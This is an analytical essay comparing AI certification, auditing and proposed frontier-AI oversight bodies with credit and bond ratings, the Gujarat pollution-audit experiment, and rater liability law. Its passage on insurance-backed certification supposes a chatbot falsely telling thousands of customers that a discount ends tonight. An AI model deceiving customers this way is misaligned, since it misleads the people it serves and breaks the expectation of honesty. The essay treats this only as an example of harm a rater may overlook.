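The AI Act also lets developers challenge one kind of organisation that resembles a rater. Some high-risk systems need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a government has approved to assess them. A notified body must give reasons if it suspends or withdraws a certificate, and developers must be able to appeal against its decisions. But many high-risk systems don't need an outside assessment, and the appeal right doesn't cover voluntary schemes such as AIUC-1 or the AIQ Score.

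Congress passed the credit laws to protect millions of individuals who had no contract with the bureaus and couldn't bargain with them. AI developers are companies, and under certification schemes such as AIUC-1 they are the rater's customers, so they can ask for a report and an appeal before they sign. Lawmakers therefore have less reason to protect developers than they had to protect borrowers. The closest precedent is cybersecurity ratings. Raters scored companies without their permission, and in 2017 they accepted voluntary principles on access, disputes and appeals. Developers whose systems are rated without their consent are likely to demand similar terms. Suppliers that license a rated model will need help from its developer to use those terms.

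## Who should pay the rater, and who answers for a wrong score?

Lenders buy credit scores. A borrower can pay to see their own score, but can't choose which score a lender uses or switch to a more generous bureau. AI scores are more like bond ratings, because developers usually pay for their own assessments, and a company that wants AIUC-1 certification also picks its auditor.

A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and its issuer is the company or government that borrowed the money. Agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch grade bonds by how likely the issuer is to repay. S&P's grades run from AAA down to D. The issuer usually pays for the grade, an arrangement called issuer-pays. This has worked tolerably for ordinary company and government bonds, but it failed for mortgage bonds before the 2008 financial crisis.

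### Ratings with the force of law

John Moody sold the first public bond ratings to investors in 1909. *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* (White, 2013) describes how regulators later made financial institutions heed the agencies' ratings. In 1936 federal bank regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the recognised rating manuals classed as speculative. Insurance and pension regulators came to use ratings too. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, created an official category of rating agency and put Moody's, S&P and Fitch in it. It approved only four more over the next 25 years, and after mergers only the original three remained at the end of 2000.

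The agencies began to charge issuers in the late 1960s and early 1970s. White suggests they did so because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share a rating manual without paying for it, and because issuers now needed ratings to sell their bonds to banks and insurers. As early as 1968, a reporter asked an S&P vice president whether the fees might create a conflict of interest, and he said they would not.

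Regulators' reliance on ratings made this conflict more dangerous. Banks needed the official grade whether or not they believed it, so an agency could give issuers inflated grades without losing its readers. Some investors even preferred inflated grades, because a bank that held a risky bond with a safe rating could earn the higher interest without setting aside the capital that regulators would otherwise have required.

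By June 2009, 63% of the mortgage-backed bonds from 2005 to 2007 that were first rated AAA had lost that rating, and 52% had fallen below investment grade, meaning they were now rated speculative. According to Rusch, in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*, the majority of the official inquiry into the crisis called the rating agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", though four members dissented. *Ratings Reform* (2011) blames weak incentives: the three agencies had little competition, courts rarely held them liable, and issuers paid them.

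Issuer-pays was one of several causes. Almost everyone in the mortgage market believed that house prices would keep rising, so White thinks the ratings would have been too optimistic even without issuer-pays. The agencies' default models had also stopped working as lenders checked borrowers less carefully.

### Did the change of payer raise ratings?

The crisis is poor evidence on this question because so much else went wrong at the same time. S&P's decision to start charging issuers in July 1974 is a cleaner test, since Moody's had made the same change four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. An improvement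 in companies' finances can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. It lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had simply decided it had been too strict, we would expect other bonds to have risen too. The study is therefore good evidence that charging issuers raises ratings, but the effect was much smaller than the rating errors on mortgage bonds 30 years later.

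Defenders of issuer-pays argue that reputation restrains the agencies. If investors stop trusting an agency, issuers have no reason to pay for its ratings, so it should not risk its long-term income for one client's fee. White finds that this mostly worked for company and government bonds, where he knows of no noticeable case of an agency giving in to an issuer. These bonds have thousands of issuers, so losing one does an agency little harm. Outside analysts can also read an issuer's public accounts and point out a suspiciously generous grade.

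Mortgage bonds had neither safeguard, because about a dozen issuers accounted for 80 to 90% of them and outsiders could rarely see the details of the underlying loans. An agency that offends one issuer risks 0.1% of its revenue if 1,000 issuers pay it equal fees, but about 7% on average if 12 issuers provide 85% of its revenue.

Like the agencies that rated mortgage bonds, a company that rates only the most advanced AI models would have few possible customers, and much of its evidence would be confidential. A company that certifies thousands of products built on those models would risk a smaller share of its income by failing one. Reputation is therefore likely to be a weaker restraint on raters of the most advanced models, where mistakes could do the most harm.

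Ratings can also be too high even if every agency is honest. White cites a model by Skreta and Veldkamp in which issuers collect several opinions and publish the best. Suppose three agencies estimate a bond's quality with independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one grade. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 grades too high on average. With five agencies, it will be 1.16 grades too high. An AI vendor that could see several auditors' results before choosing one would benefit from luck, just as a developer does when it tests 27 versions of a model and publishes the best score. More competition between auditors could therefore make certificates less reliable, unless vendors had to disclose every assessment they started.

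*Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) argues that changing who pays a rater doesn't make it competent. New issues of subprime mortgage bonds almost stopped after mid-2007, so S&P had few fees to gain by rating them generously. Yet its ratings stayed too high. In July 2008, analysts at the bank UBS identified 257 bonds they expected to lose their entire value, and all 257 eventually did. At the time of the UBS analysis, S&P still rated 39 of them investment grade. Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts had lost the skill to judge credit because the agency had made money without it for decades.

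Lack of skill is one plausible explanation. Another is that S&P was slow to downgrade the bonds because that meant admitting its earlier mistakes. Either way, Lucas's evidence is a warning for AI. The methods for measuring honesty are still weak, so even an auditor with no financial conflict could issue a certificate that predicts nothing.

### Could buyers pay instead?

If investors paid for ratings, they would have conflicts too. White points out that an investor who already owns a bond doesn't want the agency to downgrade it, while one who plans to buy it would like a lower rating because that would lower the price. Investors can also share a report with others who haven't paid. A rating that only subscribers can see is less useful to the public, whereas issuer-pays agencies publish theirs free to everyone at once.

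*China's Scandal-Hit Credit Ratings Industry Seeks a New Beginning* (Ding, Wang and Zhang, 2025) reports that over 90% of Chinese bond issuers had ratings of AA or above in early 2025, which makes the ratings nearly useless for telling issuers apart. Several agencies tried charging investors instead of issuers, but few investors were willing to pay. One of these agencies left the business in December 2024, and others switched to charging issuers. Leading agencies are now considering a compromise in which a short summary would be free and investors would pay for the full report.

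Having the rated company pay for its rating may also have a benefit, because it can lead managers to work harder. *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which a company's value depends on its managers' effort and on circumstances they don't control. Investors pay for a rating that helps them trade, so it mostly reflects those circumstances. The company pays for a rating that also responds to effort, because managers who expect to sell their shares want the share price to reward their work.

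AI certification may have a similar benefit. A company that pays for AIUC-1 finds out which safeguards its agent lacks and adds them before the final assessment, whereas a buyer who pays for a test learns about the risk but can't fix the product. However, the model is mainly about which facts a rating emphasises. The benefit would shrink if vendors could get the same certificate by pressing for an easier test.

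### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants that could cause serious pollution have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes safeguards that look strict on paper. The regulator certified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who cheated could lose its certification.

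The system still worked badly. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below what a proper audit would have cost for most of them. Some auditors apparently took no measurements, and many reported pollution just under the legal limit, where it was unlikely to attract attention.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose half the plants in each of two regions for the new system, which made four changes:

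- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports matched the engineers' measurements.

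Under the old system, 29% of reports falsely stated that a plant's pollution was within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from choosing better auditors. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones improved most.

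The researchers introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that the second-year bonus for accuracy helped. The result may also depend on the regulator's willingness to punish serious polluters.

Gujarat's old safeguards may be as useful a lesson for AI as the experiment itself. The state already had accreditation and a limit on how long an audit firm could keep a client, both of which are common proposals for AI auditors. They achieved little while the plant chose and paid the auditor and nobody repeated the measurements.

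Re-checks deter cheating only if the penalty is large enough. If an auditor earns $100,000 from a client that wants a false pass, and a rater of auditors re-checks 20% of audits and always catches a false one, the penalty must exceed $500,000. Losing accreditation could cost a large auditor that much, but a small firm with a single client would have much less to lose.

An engineer re-checking a factory after two weeks can expect to find similar equipment, but an AI vendor may have updated its system by then. Re-checking an AI score would therefore require a preserved copy of the version the auditor tested. Someone would also have to manage the auditors' assignments. White discusses a proposal for a board to randomly choose which agency rates certain bonds first. The board would have to decide which agencies were competent and set their fees, and agencies might start trying to please the board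 instead of the issuer. A board for AI audits would have a harder job, because it would have to choose among test methods that researchers still dispute.

### AIUC's combined roles

AIUC writes its standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that pass. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares this arrangement with the issuer-pays model in credit rating and cites Zack Korman's argument that it creates a conflict of interest at every step, though the paper quotes no evidence of lenient certificates. Auditors also compete for repeat business, which gives them a reason not to examine a client's documents too closely.

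AIUC's founders reply that the insurance protects against this, because losses on certified agents would directly cost AIUC money. The argument is sound if AIUC bears a large share of those losses, but a company that sells insurance can avoid most of them by selling another insurer's policies for a commission or by passing the risk to a reinsurer.

Suppose a company can certify and insure an unsafe agent. It would charge $20,000 for the certificate and $80,000 for the insurance, and the agent would cause an average of $200,000 in claims. The company's share of the premium equals the share of claims it pays, and it also earns a 20% commission on the rest of the premium. These numbers are invented and leave out the cost of testing.

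| Share of claims the company pays | Expected gain from passing the agent |
|---|---|
| None | $36,000 |
| 25% | $2,000 |
| 50% | −$32,000 |
| 100% | −$100,000 |

In this example, the company loses money by passing the unsafe agent only if it pays more than about 26% of the claims. A customer who wants to rely on AIUC's incentive should therefore ask what share of each claim AIUC itself would pay. The customer may not be able to tell from the name on the policy, since an insurer can pass on risk without telling its customers. An insurer or reinsurer that pays the rest would also have reason to check AIUC's work, and could stop doing business with it if certified agents produced too many claims.

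Even a company that promises to pay every claim can lose only what it has. If it has $20 million and a fault in one widely used model causes $500 million in claims, its owners lose $20 million and someone else bears the rest. Insurance also gives a rater no reason to look for harm that never leads to a claim. A chatbot could falsely tell thousands of customers that a discount ends tonight and cost its insurer nothing. The rater therefore has the most reason to check for frequent, expensive failures, such as wrongly issued refunds, and little reason to check for much of what people mean by honesty.

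### Proposals for independent auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors examine the companies that develop the most advanced models, and that the audits cover systems used only internally. At present, developers that grant outsiders private access can influence what those outsiders study, when they study it and what they publish. The paper recommends public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies.

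The paper calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Its co-authors include staff from AIUC and from several organisations that test AI systems, which could gain customers from compulsory audits.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance to show how much an audit can establish. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires more private information and a broader look at the company. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

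Private access therefore lets a reviewer form a better-informed opinion, but not necessarily a confident one. Suppose a reviewer reads a developer's confidential evidence and agrees that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, mainly because they aren't capable enough. A buyer who saw only the conclusion might think the reviewer had endorsed the developer's safeguards, and might still rely on it when a more capable model came out. If the confidential evidence also contained examples of weak monitoring, outsiders couldn't weigh them. The reviewer should at least publish the reasons for the conclusion and say whether the withheld material strengthens or weakens it.

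On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different institution, a Frontier AI Standards Body that would resemble FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, which the industry funds and the SEC supervises. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) describes a plan in which developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

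Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Hassabis's version won praise from the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX. But the administration's draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation has since stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

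An industry-funded body would remove some of the pressure that raters face under the issuer-pays model, because a developer couldn't take its fee to a competing rater. The industry as a whole could still press for easy tests. If three developers provided most of the money, the body might find it hard to fail all three. Making its approval a condition of release would also repeat what regulators did in 1936, when they wrote credit ratings into bank rules, since buyers would need the approval whether or not they thought the tests were good.

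Nguyen and colleagues want people without industry funding to define what counts as safe, companies to pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions to carry out the evaluations. Developers would have to commit money and model access together for several years, so they couldn't quietly withdraw either one after a bad result. Their proposal is closer to the Gujarat system than the FINRA model is, though they don't settle where enough neutral money would come from.

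They also want the body to certify processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single model's benchmark result, which may be out of date within weeks. A process certificate lasts longer but, like a governance score, is weaker evidence about any particular product. Brundage and colleagues would combine the two approaches by reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance periodically and testing again after major releases. An audit conclusion would lapse automatically once its assumptions stopped being true.

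A government rater doesn't depend on developers' fees, but it can have other weaknesses. Under Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, security agencies use a secret benchmark to decide which models have advanced cyber abilities. Participating developers then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, while the agencies keep the final decision. The centres don't depend on developers for money because their contracts restrict outside work.

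### When is a rater liable?

Some borrowers will default even if their scores are perfectly calibrated, so a default doesn't prove that a score was wrong. A law that made the rater pay for those defaults would punish it even though it had estimated the risk correctly. Liability has to depend on something else, such as false records, careless methods or deliberate deception.

American credit bureaus are responsible mainly for the accuracy of their records. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires them to follow reasonable procedures to make reports as accurate as possible. If a bureau carelessly mixes up two people's files and one of them loses a mortgage, that person can sue for the loss. If the violation is wilful, a court can award $100 to $1,000 per person without proof of a specific loss, plus punitive damages. But a borrower with an accurate file can't use this rule to claim that the score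 should have been higher, and the rule doesn't compensate a lender for a loan that went bad.

Bond raters have argued that their grades are opinions, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects as free speech. According to FindLaw's *Independent Role of Rating Agencies Affirmed*, a judge accepted this argument in 1999 when Orange County, California, sued S&P. The county called the ratings financial advice, but the judge treated them as published speech on a matter of public concern. White notes that Moody's successfully used the same defence that year against a Colorado school district it had rated unfavourably.

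Credit reports get less protection from libel suits because only a few people see them. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the agency had falsely told five subscribers that a Vermont building contractor was bankrupt. The Supreme Court upheld the contractor's $350,000 award, partly because a confidential report to a handful of customers was not a matter of public concern.

The bond raters' free speech defence became weaker when they rated complex investments for small groups of buyers. In 2009 Judge Shira Scheindlin rejected that defence at an early stage of a case over an investment fund called Cheyne, and refused to dismiss the fraud claims. Crowell & Moring's *Ratings Agencies May be Held Liable for Fraud for Misleading Ratings* (2009) notes that this departed from the general rule. The judge reasoned that the agencies had given the ratings to a select group of investors,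 not the public. According to Claims Journal (2009), she also described fees more than three times the normal rate, payable only if the agencies gave the desired ratings. A court considering whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so this ruling didn't establish that the agencies had committed fraud.

A second judge rejected the defence in the Genesee County pension fund's case over mortgage securities. International Business Times' *U.S. credit raters set back on First Amendment* reports his view that the trusts that issued the securities weren't public figures. In a law review article, Carr describes these two cases and section 933 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as part of a shift against the agencies. Section 933 made it easier to sue a rater for securities fraud if it had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the facts.

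The shift led to few victories in court. *Credit Rating Agency Litigation* (Kaplan and Hupart, 2014) found that judges had dismissed most civil lawsuits over these complex investments, usually because of how they read particular statutes and older common-law rules, not because of the First Amendment. Investors who had no contract with the agency often struggled to show that it owed them a duty. The largest payment came through a government lawsuit. Lucas reports that S&P paid $1.5 billion in 2015 to settle the Justice Department's claim that it had inflated ratings to win business.

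An AI rater's liability would probably depend on what it stated and to whom. A public leaderboard that gives its opinion of well-known models resembles the ratings in the Orange County case. A confidential report that a vendor shows to three hospitals is more like the credit report in *Greenmoss*. A court can check a factual claim, such as that the rater ran 5,000 tests, but "highly trustworthy" is harder to prove false. If raters were strictly liable only for factual errors, they might publish vague praise instead of numbers.

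A buyer who relied on a faulty AI certificate would have the same difficulty as the bond investors, since the rater's contract is usually with the vendor. A contract could give buyers the right to sue if the rater skipped a required test or concealed a result. Making the rater liable for every loss would be much more expensive. Suppose an auditor charges $50,000, and a system that it tested competently has a 1% chance of causing a $5 million loss. The expected loss equals the whole fee, so the auditor would have to at least double its price or turn away risky clients. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who follow accepted good practice, designed carefully so that victims still have someone to sue.

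A warranty can compensate buyers without making them prove that anyone was careless. A rater could copy Munich Re's performance policies and refund part of the price if a certified assistant exceeded an agreed error rate. This is feasible for handling invoices and refunds, where errors are easy to count. For honesty, the buyer and rater would first have to agree on how to tell a lie from a mistake.
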